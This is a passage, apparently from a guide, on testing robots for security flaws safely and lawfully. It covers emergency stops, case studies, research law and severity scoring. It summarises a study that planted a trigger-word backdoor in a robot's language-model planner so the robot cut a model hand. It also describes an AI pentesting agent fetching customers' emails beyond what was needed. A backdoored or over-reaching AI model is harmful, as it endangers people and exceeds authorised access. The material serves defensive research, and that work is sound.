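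Speed limits reduce the damage from any remaining risk. A machine of mass *m* moving at speed *v* has kinetic energy ½*mv*², so driving it at a quarter of its usual speed cuts the energy of a collision to a sixteenth. But an attack may override a limit set in software. Unitree sells a cheaper version of its G1 humanoid whose software prevents certain complex movements. Researchers from Darknavy unlocked them by altering the firmware, as heise online's *39C3* reported from the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Hamburg, in December 2025. Altered firmware can't lengthen a tether or raise a current limit built into a separate power supply. However, a slow test is weak evidence about an impact at full speed.

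Testers put a dummy where a person would stand. It has to resemble a person in whatever way the robot's sensors detect people, which might be shape and height for a camera, warmth for a thermal sensor, or weight and stiffness for a bumper. Otherwise the manufacturer can fairly reply that the machine would have stopped for a real person.

### An emergency stop outside the attacker's reach

On some machines the stop button only sends a message to the main computer, which then halts the motors. In a security test that computer is under attack, and whoever controls it can ignore the message, or halt the motors and then restart them. A handheld controller can have the same weakness. According to Qiao, in the Darknavy attack on a humanoid, the attackers first took control remotely, then bypassed the official controller and drove the motors directly.

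The stop therefore has to cut power to the motors through a relay that the robot's computer cannot operate. The button should connect to the relay by wire, because a radio link could fail in a shielded room or be open to the same attack. It should also latch, so that the motors stay off until someone resets it by hand.

Tsai and colleagues assume that the parts of the robot that carry out tasks cannot bypass its safety mechanism, and they say that a compromised mechanism needs a separate security analysis. A tester has to do that analysis before the main experiment. The stop has to be tested during an attack, because pressing it on an uncompromised robot would not show whether an attacker can override it. With the wheels off the ground, the team starts the attack, presses the stop, and checks that nothing the attacker sends can restart the motors.

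Cutting the power can itself cause harm, because a humanoid may fall over and a gripper may drop what it holds. Even a controlled stop can go wrong. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, tilting the water by 22.3 degrees and spilling it. When the controller accounted for the liquid's movement, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the water tilted only 5.3 degrees. The gentler stop needs a working controller, which a security tester can't count on.

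It is better to make the power cut safe in advance. A harness can hold up a humanoid, a net can catch a drone, and some arms have brakes that clamp when the power fails. If the machine has to slow down under control first, a separate timer should cut the power after a fixed delay, so that the attacked computer cannot postpone the cut.

One member of the team runs the attack and watches the screen. Another stands at the stop, outside the machine's reach, and has no other job. The machine travels a distance

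*d* = *vt* + *b*

before it comes to rest, where *v* is the highest speed the hardware allows, *t* is the time between the first sign of trouble and the loss of power, and *b* is the distance the machine coasts. At half a metre per second, with a delay of 1.5 seconds and 20 centimetres of coasting, that is 95 centimetres. Everyone, including the person at the button, should stay further away than that, plus the reach of any arm.

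### Stopping rules, rescues and force readings

The team should write its stopping rules before the test, when nobody is yet tempted to finish one more run. Typical reasons to stop are:

- The machine moves without a command or leaves the marked area.
- A person or animal enters that area.
- The video, force readings or logs drop out.
- A contact force exceeds the agreed limit.
- The emergency stop fails a check.

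Anyone present can call a stop, and the test resumes only when the team knows what went wrong.

Tsai and colleagues want researchers to report outside help as a rescue, not as prevention by the robot. Suppose the robot's own protection halts the arm in 12 of 20 attacks, the person at the button halts it in five, and the arm reaches the dummy in three. Reporting 17 successes for the protection would be misleading, because nobody knows how the five interrupted runs would have ended. The protection might have worked in anywhere from 12 to 17 of the 20 attacks, so the attack success rate is between 15 and 40 per cent.

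Tsai and colleagues also say that researchers should not present force, displacement, temperature or spillage as direct evidence about human injury. A force of 100 newtons produces a pressure of 100 kilopascals when spread over ten square centimetres of padding, but a hundred times that on an edge with an area of a tenth of a square centimetre. Injury also depends on the part of the body, the length of the contact and whether the person can pull away. Researchers can report the force, area and duration, and compare them with published limits for robots that work beside people, but they need medical or biomechanical evidence to claim that a blow would have broken a wrist.

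### The Yarbo mower, May 2026

Yarbo sells a robot that costs about $5,000, moves on tank treads and takes attachments for mowing, clearing snow or blowing leaves. Makris began by examining its phone app in March 2026 and its stored files in April, according to the timeline in *CVE-2026-7413* (2026), an advisory from AHA!, the hackers' group through which he published.

Makris found that every robot had the same administrator password, and that each firmware update restored it if the owner had changed it. A hidden remote-access service, which owners couldn't switch off, survived a factory reset. Anyone with access to one robot could access them all. Hollister's (2026) article in The Verge, *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower*, reported that Makris was tracking more than 11,000 machines worldwide. He could drive them, look through their cameras, and read their owners' email addresses,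 Wi-Fi passwords and locations. He demonstrated this by steering a robot in upstate New York while it was mowing, and nothing in the article suggests that its owner had agreed. Hollister then visited two other owners and showed them their own Wi-Fi passwords.

Makris first contacted Yarbo on 12 April. He could not find a security contact, and customer support described the remote access as a safe feature that engineers used only to diagnose customers' problems. The company told him that his mower "remains completely secure and under your exclusive control." Makris concluded that Yarbo would not fix the flaws without public pressure, and he published his findings on 7 May, 25 days after his first message and before Yarbo had repaired them.

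Hollister wanted to find out whether obstacle avoidance or some other safeguard would stop the mower if he lay in its path. One of the owners, Matt Petach, let him use a mower at his house. Petach and Makris joined by video call, Makris from Germany nearly 6,000 miles away, so Hollister was alone with the robot when he lay down. The blades were not spinning, and Makris drove the mower in reverse so that the treads would reach him first. The 200-pound machine climbed onto Hollister's chest and pinned him to the ground before Makris backed it off. Futurism's *Hacker Takes Over Robot Lawnmower, Runs Over Innocent Man* notes that he was unhurt, but Hollister wrote that the experiment "wasn't quite as safe as I thought."

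The two precautions reduced the danger, but the main protection, a person standing at an emergency stop, was missing. Only Makris, who was carrying out the attack, could call it off, and the internet connection needed to do so might have failed while the mower was on top of Hollister. The blades were still, but they were on a machine whose computer Makris controlled. The mowing unit is one of several attachments, so removing it would have been safer.

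A second person at the emergency stop button might not have been enough either. Makris told Hollister that an attacker can send a command to unlock the mower after someone presses the button. The article reports no test of this claim. If Makris is right, the button depends on the computer under attack, and only a separate power switch would have protected Hollister.

Yarbo's position changed quickly after publication. On 7 May it had told The Verge about a fix for one problem in how its app communicates with the company's servers. The next day, co-founder Kenneth Kohlmann wrote in a statement from Yarbo (2026) that the core findings were accurate and that the first response had not reflected how serious they were. He apologised and said the company had temporarily disabled the remote connections and reset the shared passwords.

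Yarbo still planned to keep remote access for authorised staff. Hollister's *Yarbo says it will remove the intentional backdoor* (2026) reports that the company had conceded this too by the following Monday, when Kohlmann promised that the feature would exist only on machines whose owners chose to install it. By then, the first 1,000 machines had received new firmware.

In a later update, Yarbo (2026) acknowledged further findings that Makris had reported through coordinated disclosure. On 11 June the US cyber security agency CISA warned in an advisory, *Yarbo Android/iOS Mobile Application and Cloud Infrastructure* (2026), that attackers might be able to send operating commands to the fleet. Yarbo has since said that each robot has its own credentials, that users can command only machines they own or have permission to use, and that the key improvements are complete.

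Those are the company's own statements. Makris had not yet been able to check the first fixes when he spoke to The Verge on 8 May, according to Hollister's *Here is Yarbo's promise to fix the robot mower* (2026). None of the three updates mentions the emergency stop. Tighter limits on who can send commands make a remote restart less likely, but they don't make the stop button independent of the computer.

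### A person or a dummy

Hollister's test added less technical evidence than it seems to. Makris had already shown that he could steer the mowers, so the remaining question was whether the machine would stop for a person. But he drove it backwards to protect Hollister, and a mower's obstacle detection may work differently in reverse, or not at all, so the result is weak evidence of what it would do on a normal forward pass. Using a weighted dummy and no blades would have been safer, and Makris could have driven forwards, repeated the run twenty times and measured the force.

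Testing with a person would reveal more than testing with a dummy if the sensors responded to a property that no dummy could imitate, but Hollister's article gives no reason to think so here. A stronger argument for the stunt is that it drew attention. Makris had spent weeks contacting customer support without success, and the company apologised a day after the story appeared. However, Makris's full technical report came out at the same time, and the story also contained the map of machines and the leaked passwords. In the statement, Kohlmann responds to the report and doesn't mention the reporter under the mower. The stunt may well have helped, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the report and the other material in the story.

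The best-known precedent, which involved an ordinary car rather than a physical AI system, had the same problem. In July 2015 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely attacked a Jeep Cherokee while Andy Greenberg, a journalist at Wired, drove it at 70 miles per hour on a public highway in St Louis. By Greenberg's account, they disabled the transmission on a stretch with no hard shoulder while a lorry approached from behind, and he begged them by phone to stop. As with the mower, the test relied on the attackers to act as the emergency stop. They waited to test the brakes until the Jeep was in an empty lot, where it slid into a ditch.

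Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles three days after the article appeared. The researchers had been sharing their work with the company for about nine months, and it had already released a software update, but owners had to install it from a USB stick or visit a dealer. Publicity probably helped turn that optional update into a recall. It is much less clear that the test had to take place on a highway, since filming the same attack on a closed track would have proved the same flaw. Greenberg had agreed to take part, but the test also put at risk a lorry driver who had not. The Yarbo test was better because it put only a volunteer at risk.

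Darknavy has used both people and dummies as targets. Qiao describes a humanoid rushing at a reporter but doesn't say it hit the person, and a responsible team could not have allowed that. According to Villpress' *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hacked Just Through Spoken Commands*, a hijacked Unitree robot struck a mannequin at GEEKCon in Shanghai. In a recording the team showed in Hamburg, a G1 threw powerful punches at a test dummy. Using dummies was safer and let the researchers show the whole action.

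Villpress treats the blow to the mannequin as proof that the robot could cause real physical harm, but none of the reports gives the force of the blow. In heise online's account, the punches came from the team's work on the firmware, while a separate recording showed the team taking over a G1 by radio. Both results are serious, but neither shows a radio attack making an unaltered robot punch someone. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, the team's summary of the talk, Qu writes more cautiously that the weaknesses "could allow" attackers to turn a robot's physical abilities into a weapon. Unitree replied that it could fix the radio flaw only in its next generation of hardware, so putting a person in front of the robot would not have produced a patch any sooner.

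The knife test at IROS 2026, a robotics conference, was set up safely, but some of the claims about it went too far. Researchers at Binghamton University planted a backdoor in the language model that planned a service robot's tasks. Normally the robot found an apple, put it on a chopping board and cut it. When the instruction contained a secret trigger word, the robot cut a model of a human hand instead. *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes the hand as a model. The photograph's alt text (a description for readers who can't see it) describes the knife as fake, but the caption refers to a person's hand.

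The test shows that a backdoor in the planner can redirect a real arm from one object to another. The team planted the backdoor itself, so the test does not show how easily an outsider could plant one in a commercial robot. The knife was fake, so the test also does not show that the arm could cut flesh. Yet *MuTRAP* (2025), the team's paper on the attack, concludes that the real-robot demonstration shows the threat "can be fatal." Koetsier (2026), in *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario*, repeated that sentence under a headline about a hacked robot stabbing a "human" hand, and DeGeurin's headline describes robots slicing off fingers.

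The team was right not to use a real blade, but it could have supported those claims by measuring the force and speed of the arm holding the fake knife and asking an injury specialist what a sharp one would do under the same conditions. Without such measurements, the accurate description is that the robot moved a fake knife against a model hand on command.

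## Staying off other people's machines and within the law

Testing a robot you own can still give you access to other people's robots. Many robots log in to the manufacturer's cloud service, which passes commands, maps and video between each machine and its owner's phone. The service should check both that a request comes from a real customer and that the robot belongs to that customer. If it skips the second check, the credentials stored in one shop-bought robot can give access to every robot on the service. Giving all machines the same password, as Yarbo did with its mowers, creates the same problem.

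Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes such a gap at Unitree. Until July 2026, the company's cloud service would give any logged-in customer the secret key to someone else's G1 humanoid. Olivier Laflamme, who found the flaw, combined it with other flaws to take over a G1 from Bluetooth range. He believed the attack could spread from robot to robot, but tested this only on two robots in one room.

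The same article reports figures from a new public database of flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. Of 255 flaws specific to robots, attackers could exploit 167 over a network without logging in or needing the owner to do anything. Not all of those expose a whole fleet, but a researcher who finds one has to work out early whose machines it exposes.

### Two machines, a silent count and an early stop

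A team can usually prove a fleet-wide flaw with two robots of its own. It registers them to separate accounts and tries to control one with the other's credentials. If that works, the service isn't checking ownership, and taking over a stranger's robot would add no evidence.

The team can estimate how many machines are exposed by counting those whose messages already reach it, without sending them anything. This is still intrusive because the messages may contain locations or floor plans, so the team should keep a running total and discard the contents. The manufacturer already knows how many robots it has online, and the team can ask for the number in its report.

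The team should also stop testing as soon as personal data appears. Once a stranger's mailbox or camera feed opens, the team has proof of the flaw and can note the time and the kind of data, close the connection and write the report.

### The Shark vacuums

A researcher who uses the name tokay0 kept close to this rule. According to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Shark Vacuum Flaw Could Let Attackers Control Other Vacuums Region-Wide* (2026), he took the digital certificate out of a Shark vacuum he had bought and found that the cloud service accepted it for other people's vacuums in the same region. He then bought a different model to use only as a target. With the first robot's certificate, he took control of the second and watched its camera while it drove around. Using a different model also showed that correct limits on a robot's own certificate didn't protect its owner. The second robot's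 certificate had those limits, but the robot still accepted commands sent with the first robot's certificate.

To estimate the scale, tokay0 watched one cloud region for 24 hours. He saw 1,517,605 serial numbers, and 673,816 of those devices (44 per cent) sent a certain type of reply. He took this as a sign that they would run such commands, though it is weaker evidence than testing them. He said in his headline that millions of vacuums were vulnerable, but Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) quotes him as writing that "it is difficult to estimate the exact number of affected devices".

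It is less clear whether tokay0 counted the devices without sending them anything. Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) says he only observed them communicating, while Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* says they replied to "a command probe". If tokay0 sent that probe, he sent a command, however harmless, to hundreds of thousands of strangers' machines. He probably didn't, since most accounts describe passive monitoring and SharkNinja's own systems could have prompted the replies. Even so, CyberInsider reports that he monitored more than 10.5 million messages, nearly all of them presumably from other people's homes.

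He had sent SharkNinja the details on 11 March 2026. The company promised to give him a completion date by 10 July but did not, so he published on 13 July and withheld his scripts. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that he recorded the flaw as patched on 20 July, and SharkNinja told Tom's Hardware that it had "completely addressed" the problem. The timing suggests that publication sped up the fix, although the company may have been close to finishing anyway.

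### The DJI Romo vacuums

Sammy Azdoufal found a flaw in DJI's servers by accident while trying to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding tool, Claude Code, to work out how the vacuum communicated with the servers. When he presented the access token for his own robot, the servers gave him an owner's access to about 7,000 robots. He demonstrated this to The Verge in February 2026, and Digitpatrox reposted The Verge's report as *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*. In nine minutes, his laptop listed 6,700 DJI devices in 24 countries and collected more than 100,000 of their messages, which showed the rooms the robots were cleaning and the obstacles they had met.

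Azdoufal was careful with the most intrusive functions, trying the camera on his own robot and, he says, with a friend. When the reporter wondered whether the AI tool had invented the robots, a colleague at The Verge supplied the serial number of a Romo he was reviewing. Azdoufal could see that it was cleaning the living room with 80 per cent of its battery left, and within minutes he had an accurate floor plan of the colleague's home. This test, with one consenting owner, was enough to prove the flaw. The live map of thousands of other robots made the demonstration more dramatic, but it meant collecting data from people who had not consented. Azdoufal also widened access by giving someone else a read-only version of his app.

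Azdoufal defended going public early by saying that he had exposed no sensitive data, was not a security professional and just wanted the flaw fixed. His demonstration was useful because it showed that the flaw remained. About half an hour before thousands of robots appeared on his screen, DJI had told The Verge that the problem was resolved. The company later said that its first patch, on 8 February, had not reached every server, and that it completed a second on 10 February. But the reviewer's robot alone would have shown that the fix was incomplete.

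DJI says in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that it found the flaw itself in late January, that two researchers later reported it, and that it found no evidence of misuse. According to Tom's Hardware's *Engineer receives $30,000 for exposing a vulnerability affecting 7,000 robot vacuum cleaners*, DJI agreed to pay Azdoufal $30,000 for one of his discoveries but didn't specify which. The payment doesn't give other researchers permission to do the same. In 2017 DJI had a dispute with Kevin Finisterre, who later helped find the Unitree Bluetooth flaw, over his report of exposed customer data. He took a letter from DJI's lawyers as a threat under US computer crime law.

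### Three consumer robots and an AI agent

The hardest case to judge is a March 2026 study in which an AI agent did much of the searching for flaws. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) tested a Hookii robot mower, a Hypershell powered exoskeleton that helps its wearer walk, and a HOBOT window-cleaning robot. Most of the team works at Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that develops the agent, CAI, and a defence product for robots. The team gave CAI only each product's name. CAI then looked for network and wireless connections, tested them for weaknesses and, where feasible, built working attacks, while a human operator supervised.

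The study lists 38 flaws: nine in the mower, 12 in the exoskeleton and 17 in the window cleaner. Four have weaker support. The team found two of these by reading code and had no working attack for them, saw another only once, and inferred the fourth from a chip's default settings. Another two of the 38 are failures to respect data protection rights. The other 32 include missing logins, shared passwords and firmware updates without a proper check on who made them.

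CAI took about seven hours, and would have taken roughly three with three agents working in parallel. The researchers estimate that experts would have needed 33 hours. Neither figure is a controlled measurement, and people guided the AI throughout, so the comparison is between experts and people using an AI agent. The one human test they cite, by an outside team on the exoskeleton, took about five hours and had similar results. The paper's abstract says such work would previously have taken "months", which is hard to reconcile with 33 hours, even allowing for several specialists working at once. CAI probably did save time, but much less than the abstract suggests.

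On the mower, CAI found a password that every Hookii robot shared. It used the password to reach the company's message server, then got into the server's management page because Hookii had never changed the factory login. From there it listed 267 connected mowers with their internet addresses. The team says it confirmed that it could send commands to any of them, but does not say whether it sent any to a stranger's mower.

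With the exoskeleton, the team went further into other people's data. It found the password to a Hypershell support mailbox and ran a script that fetched the 20 most recent emails. It estimated the total at about 3,300 from the mailbox's records. The study describes account recovery codes for PayPal and Shopify in the mailbox, so someone, or the AI agent, must have looked at the messages' contents. The team also confirmed that it could retrieve exoskeleton owners' email addresses and usage histories.

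The team showed restraint elsewhere. It found administrator passwords for Hypershell's databases but did not try them on the live systems. It tested the window cleaner's firmware weakness with harmless data and did not switch off the suction while the robot was on a window.

Critics could reasonably fault several other steps. A second mower on a separate account would have shown that the password was shared, and opening the mailbox without fetching any messages would have shown that its password worked. The paper also prints the internet address of an unidentified outsider who had downloaded data from Hookii's server. It includes working login details, despite saying that exploitation details are being withheld until patches arrive. The best defence is that the 267 mowers prove a danger to real customers, which a manufacturer could otherwise dismiss as a laboratory result. This argument supports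 counting the mowers, but not downloading customers' emails.

The human supervision also offers limited reassurance. Operators stepped in for safety reasons when tests reached the manufacturers' cloud systems, but the study doesn't record what they stopped, and CAI still got as far as Hookii's management page. An agent can fetch 20 emails before its supervisor reads the first line of its log, so a firm boundary has to be technical. Blocking outgoing traffic by default, as when isolating a simulator, would work here too, with a person approving each exception.

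Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried to contact all three manufacturers before publishing. Hypershell replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports or external security research submissions". The study does not report an answer from the other two. The team also chose not to request CVE identifiers, arguing that the system is overloaded and mainly gives researchers a credential without getting products fixed. This is partly true, but identifiers also let owners, shops and security teams track a flaw when the manufacturer won't discuss it, so Hypershell's refusal made them more useful.

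### United States law

The main US computer crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes access to a computer without authorisation. Owners can authorise tests on their own robots, but not on the manufacturer's server or a neighbour's machine. Azdoufal argued that he had bypassed nothing, because the servers accepted his own token. American law doesn't clearly settle whether that is a defence. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them. The Court left open whether only technical barriers can make an area off limits, or contracts and written policies can too.

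Since May 2022, Justice Department policy has been that federal prosecutors should decline charges under the act when the evidence shows that someone did, and intended, only good-faith security research. The work must be designed to avoid harming individuals or the public, and the researcher must use the findings mainly to make that class of machines, or the people who use them, safer. A two-robot test fits this description well, and much better than downloading customers' emails does. The policy gives researchers no rights they can enforce in court, and it does not bind state prosecutors or stop a manufacturer from suing.

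Getting at a robot's software often means breaking a digital lock, which section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally forbids. The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions every three years. The set adopted in October 2024, which runs until October 2027, keeps one for good-faith security research on a lawfully acquired device, or on a computer whose owner has agreed to the research. This exemption covers unlocking the firmware of a robot the team has bought, but it is not a defence to computer crime charges and does not cover distributing tools that break the lock.

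In the same round, the Copyright Office recommended against an exemption for people who test generative AI for bias and other harmful output. It reasoned that the obstacles those researchers described, such as suspended accounts and restrictive terms of service, did not come from section 1201. The security research exemption can cover extracting a robot's firmware to look for a flaw, but whether a researcher may jailbreak the language model that the robot reaches over the internet depends mostly on the model provider's terms.

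### The United Kingdom and the European Union

British law gives researchers less freedom. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to access a computer knowing that the access is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised without the consent of someone entitled to give it, even if the system has no ownership check. The act has no defence for good-faith research, though prosecutors can decide that a case is not in the public interest. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was working on a legal defence for researchers. Until such a defence is in force and its conditions are known, a British team should get written permission before it accesses a manufacturer's cloud service.

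The EU has no single rule. A 2013 directive requires member states to criminalise intentional access without right where someone gets past a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor, and each country writes its own offence. The NIS2 directive of 2022 requires each state to appoint a coordinator for disclosure and encourages governments to address researchers' legal risk, but it does not itself protect them. (Separate laws impose duties on manufacturers.)

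Some countries have gone further. Belgium introduced a legal safe harbour in 2023 for researchers who act without intent to harm, do no more than they need to, report promptly and do not publish without the national cyber security agency's consent. Portugal adopted an exemption in December 2025 with conditions on proportionality, reporting and data deletion. A team working across borders can't rely on the most generous of these laws, because the robot, the server and the researcher may be in three countries.

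Data protection law also applies. *Cybersecurity AI* criticises robot makers for breaching the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, but a Spanish company that downloads customers' emails also needs a lawful reason to hold them. Intending to improve security may help to justify a brief, accidental look at personal data, but it is a weaker justification for using a script to collect it.

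### Safe harbours from manufacturers and model providers

A manufacturer can reduce researchers' legal risk by promising not to sue, but the protection depends on the conditions attached. The UK version of SharkNinja's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, as it stood in August 2026, treats research as authorised only if it meets every condition. Researchers must stop once they have confirmed a flaw or come across sensitive data, and must keep the details secret until SharkNinja has fixed the flaw or allowed publication in writing. The promise also lapses if the researcher has broken "any applicable law". This is partly circular, because researchers want such a promise mainly out of fear that the test itself might count as unlawful access.

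In a more generous American version from July 2025, SharkNinja asks for a reasonable time to fix a flaw before publication but does not require written permission. Its promise not to pursue legal action has no clause about other laws. In June 2026 another SharkNinja page still began with the simpler promise. Researchers should therefore save a dated copy of the policy and ask the company which version applies.

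The difference could have mattered to tokay0. He broke the stricter version's secrecy condition by publishing before the fix, though four months might well count as a reasonable time under the other version. If he had confirmed the flaw before he began his 24-hour count, the count could have broken the stopping condition in both. So even a count that seems modest to a researcher may fall outside the manufacturer's permission.

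Model providers have tended to protect research on ordinary security flaws before research on model behaviour. When OpenAI opened its bug bounty, a scheme that pays for reported flaws, in April 2023, it excluded problems with the content of its models' responses. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue good-faith testers and to protect them from account suspension, which can end a study without a lawsuit. HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026, but it applies only to companies that have adopted it.

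A promise from one company does not bind the others involved in the same robot. A robot maker can authorise an attack on its own app, but it can't stop the model provider from closing an account or the cloud host from objecting to traffic on its servers. Before testing beyond its own machines, a team needs each company whose systems it will touch to give written permission that lists the accounts and robots the team may use. Even then, a company can't consent on behalf of people whose homes its robots are filming.

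## Rating how dangerous a flaw is

Security teams with more flaws than they can fix at once usually sort them by a severity score. The standard one is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10 and belongs to FIRST, a US-based non-profit that supports computer security incident teams. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high, and higher scores as critical. Most public databases list the base score, which covers how easily an attacker can use the flaw and how that affects the computer.

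FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the specification for CVSS version 4.0, puts "life or property threatened" outside the scope of CVSS but adds optional safety values. Many robot flaws still have scores from version 3.1, whose base score has no term for injury.

### A worked score in version 3.1

CVE-2025-35027 is the command injection flaw in Unitree's shared firmware that lets a nearby attacker run any command on the robot. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, from the US National Vulnerability Database, build the base score from two parts. For a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component, they are:

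Exploitability = 8.22 × access × complexity × privileges × user action

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality (the attacker reads data), integrity (the attacker alters data or software) and availability (the system stops working). The score is the sum of the two parts, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. The table gives the weight for each input, first as published and then with two inputs changed.

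| Input | As published | With two changes |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Adjacent, 0.62 | Adjacent, 0.62 |
| Complexity | Low, 0.77 | Low, 0.77 |
| Privileges needed | Low, 0.62 | None, 0.85 |
| User action | None, 0.85 | None, 0.85 |
| Confidentiality loss | High, 0.56 | High, 0.56 |
| Integrity loss | High, 0.56 | High, 0.56 |
| Availability loss | None, 0 | High, 0.56 |
| **Exploitability** | 2.07 | 2.84 |
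| **Impact** | 5.18 | 5.87 |
| **Base score** | 7.3 | 8.8 |

The first change is to the login requirement. The published score assumes that the attacker already has a basic user's access. But AHA!, which wrote the advisory behind GCVE's entry, calls this requirement "somewhat misleading", because a related flaw, CVE-2025-60250, lets anyone in Bluetooth range get past the login. Under FIRST's guidance for version 4.0, a flaw that needs only built-in credentials usually counts as requiring no privileges.

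The published value is still defensible if each flaw needs its own score. If Unitree repaired the login, the command injection would remain, but only a logged-in user could exploit it. That matters to the engineer planning the repairs, but an owner faces both flaws together. Changing only the published value raises the score to 8.1.

The second change is easier to defend. Someone who can run any command on a robot can presumably shut it down, and the same advisory describes the attacker's technical control as total, so rating the availability loss as "none" looks like a mistake. With both changes, the score is 8.8. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cyber security agency, gives the same score to a later flaw that lets an attacker take over the Unitree G1 without logging in.

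Neither change accounts for the robot's body. Impact can't exceed 5.87 in this calculation, and a total loss of all three properties reaches that limit. Hijacking an office printer would therefore score the same 8.8 as hijacking a humanoid robot if the attacker had the same access.

### Where version 4.0 puts safety

Version 4.0 separates harm to the vulnerable system from harm to "subsequent systems", which can include people. It records safety in two places, but only one affects the score.

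The first is a supplemental value that the manufacturer or an outside assessor can add, and it never changes the score. "Present" means the flaw could predictably cause anything from one major injury to multiple deaths, and "negligible" means minor injuries at worst. FIRST warns that a missing value doesn't mean there is no danger.

The second is an environmental value, which the owner sets to reflect where and how the machine operates. An owner who expects a major injury or worse can set the effect on subsequent systems to "safety", which is more severe than "high". CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4* lists all 48 combinations of these effects, and the 21 that reach the top level all include the safety value. Without it, even a total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability in the subsequent system reaches only the middle level.

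A published base score therefore can't reach that top level, however dangerous the machine. FIRST leaves this to owners because the same robot arm is more dangerous beside a worker than inside a cage. That reasoning suits a component sold for many uses better than it suits a lawn mower, whose manufacturer knows it will run near people. A hospital's security team might recalculate the score, but a family with a robot mower almost certainly won't, so the children next door depend on the published score.

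Assessors don't always fill in the supplemental value either. GCVE's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026) describes a missing identity check in the Go2. A nearby attacker can use it to plant code that runs with full privileges when someone presses a button on the controller. The flaw scores 8.5 in version 4.0 and 8.0 in version 3.1. Its safety value is "not defined", and the record lists no effect on anything outside the robot.

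A related flaw shows how much a score depends on the assessor. It lets a tampered program from the Go2's phone app run on the robot with full privileges. NVD's *CVE-2026-27510 Detail* rates it 6.4 (medium) under version 4.0, while Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-27510* (2026) lists 9.6 (critical) under version 3.1. The lower score counts damage only to the subsequent system, apparently because the assessor treated the app as the vulnerable system and the robot as separate.

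Under FIRST's rule, a part that serves only one product belongs to that product, so the app and the robot arguably count as one system. Counting the damage as damage to that system would raise the score to at least 8.5, the score of CVE-2026-27509, which has otherwise identical values and a shorter reach. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) lists such differences of interpretation among the general weaknesses of CVSS. Anyone quoting a score should also give the version and the individual values.

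### The Robot Vulnerability Scoring System

*Towards an open standard for assessing the severity of robot security vulnerabilities* (Mayoral Vilches, Gil-Uriarte and colleagues, 2018) presents the Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS), an extension of CVSS version 3 meant to include injury in the base score. One reason for the extension was the CVSS score of a flaw in a plug-in car device that could let an attacker cause a crash. The flaw scored 7.6, and counting effects beyond the device raised the score only to 8.8.

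RVSS adds a safety term, H, to the impact formula:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A) + 1.2 × H]

H is 0.35 if the flaw could harm people, 0.15 if it could harm only the surroundings, and 0 if there is no hazard or it is unknown whether there is one. A hazard to people therefore adds 6.42 × 1.2 × 0.35, or about 2.7 points. With that term, the published values for CVE-2025-35027 give a score of 10 instead of 7.3.

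RVSS also distinguishes robots in public places from robots in restricted or isolated places, which can lower a score. The score for a flaw in Robotis educational robots fell from 9.1 to 7.7, mainly because the attacker would need to be close to a robot that normally stays indoors.

But the safety term is crude. A bruise and a death both add 2.7 points, and an unknown hazard adds nothing. The cap at 10 removes further distinctions. A slow telepresence robot, which Mayoral Vilches and colleagues describe as posing little danger, scores 10, the same as a group of industrial arms whose safety mechanisms an attacker could disable.

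Another term raises the score as a flaw gets older, to penalise manufacturers that don't fix it. This mixes the manufacturer's conduct with the danger of the flaw. The paper is also inconsistent about the multiplier for flaws between one and three years old, which is 1.2 in the text, 1.3 in the specification and 1.1 in a worked example. The evaluation consists of four cases scored by the system's inventors, so it doesn't show whether independent assessors would agree.

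### SSVC, a decision instead of a number

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which CISA and Carnegie Mellon University developed, uses a decision tree instead of adding unlike things together. An analyst answers a series of questions, and the answers lead to a recommended action. CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* has five inputs: whether attackers already use the flaw, how much control it gives them, whether they can automate the attack, how much essential work depends on the system, and the effect on public well-being. The four outcomes range from "Track" to "Act". Under "Act", senior managers get involved and the organisation fixes the flaw as soon as possible.

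CERT/CC's *Safety Impact* has four levels: minor injuries at worst, major injury, loss of life and multiple loss of life. The level also depends on whether the operator can keep the machine safe. A flaw that requires the operator's full attention belongs at the second level, and one that the operator cannot counter belongs at the third, even without direct evidence of a death. This suits robots well because a takeover is more dangerous if it disables the stop button.

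The method takes judgement and time. *Prompting the Priorities* (2025) notes that sorting flaws by hand becomes difficult for organisations with thousands of them. CERT/CC leaves specialists in each field to work out how to gather the evidence for a safety level. Financial and psychological harm can also set the level, so "major injury" and "several bankruptcies" can get the same label.

The bigger problem for robot owners is that the public data leave out the danger to people, so someone else has to judge it, as with CVSS. CISA adds some SSVC answers to public CVE records, but its entry for CVE-2026-27509 covers only the state of exploitation, whether an attack can be automated, and how much technical control it gives the attacker.

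### Why an attack success rate is not a severity rating

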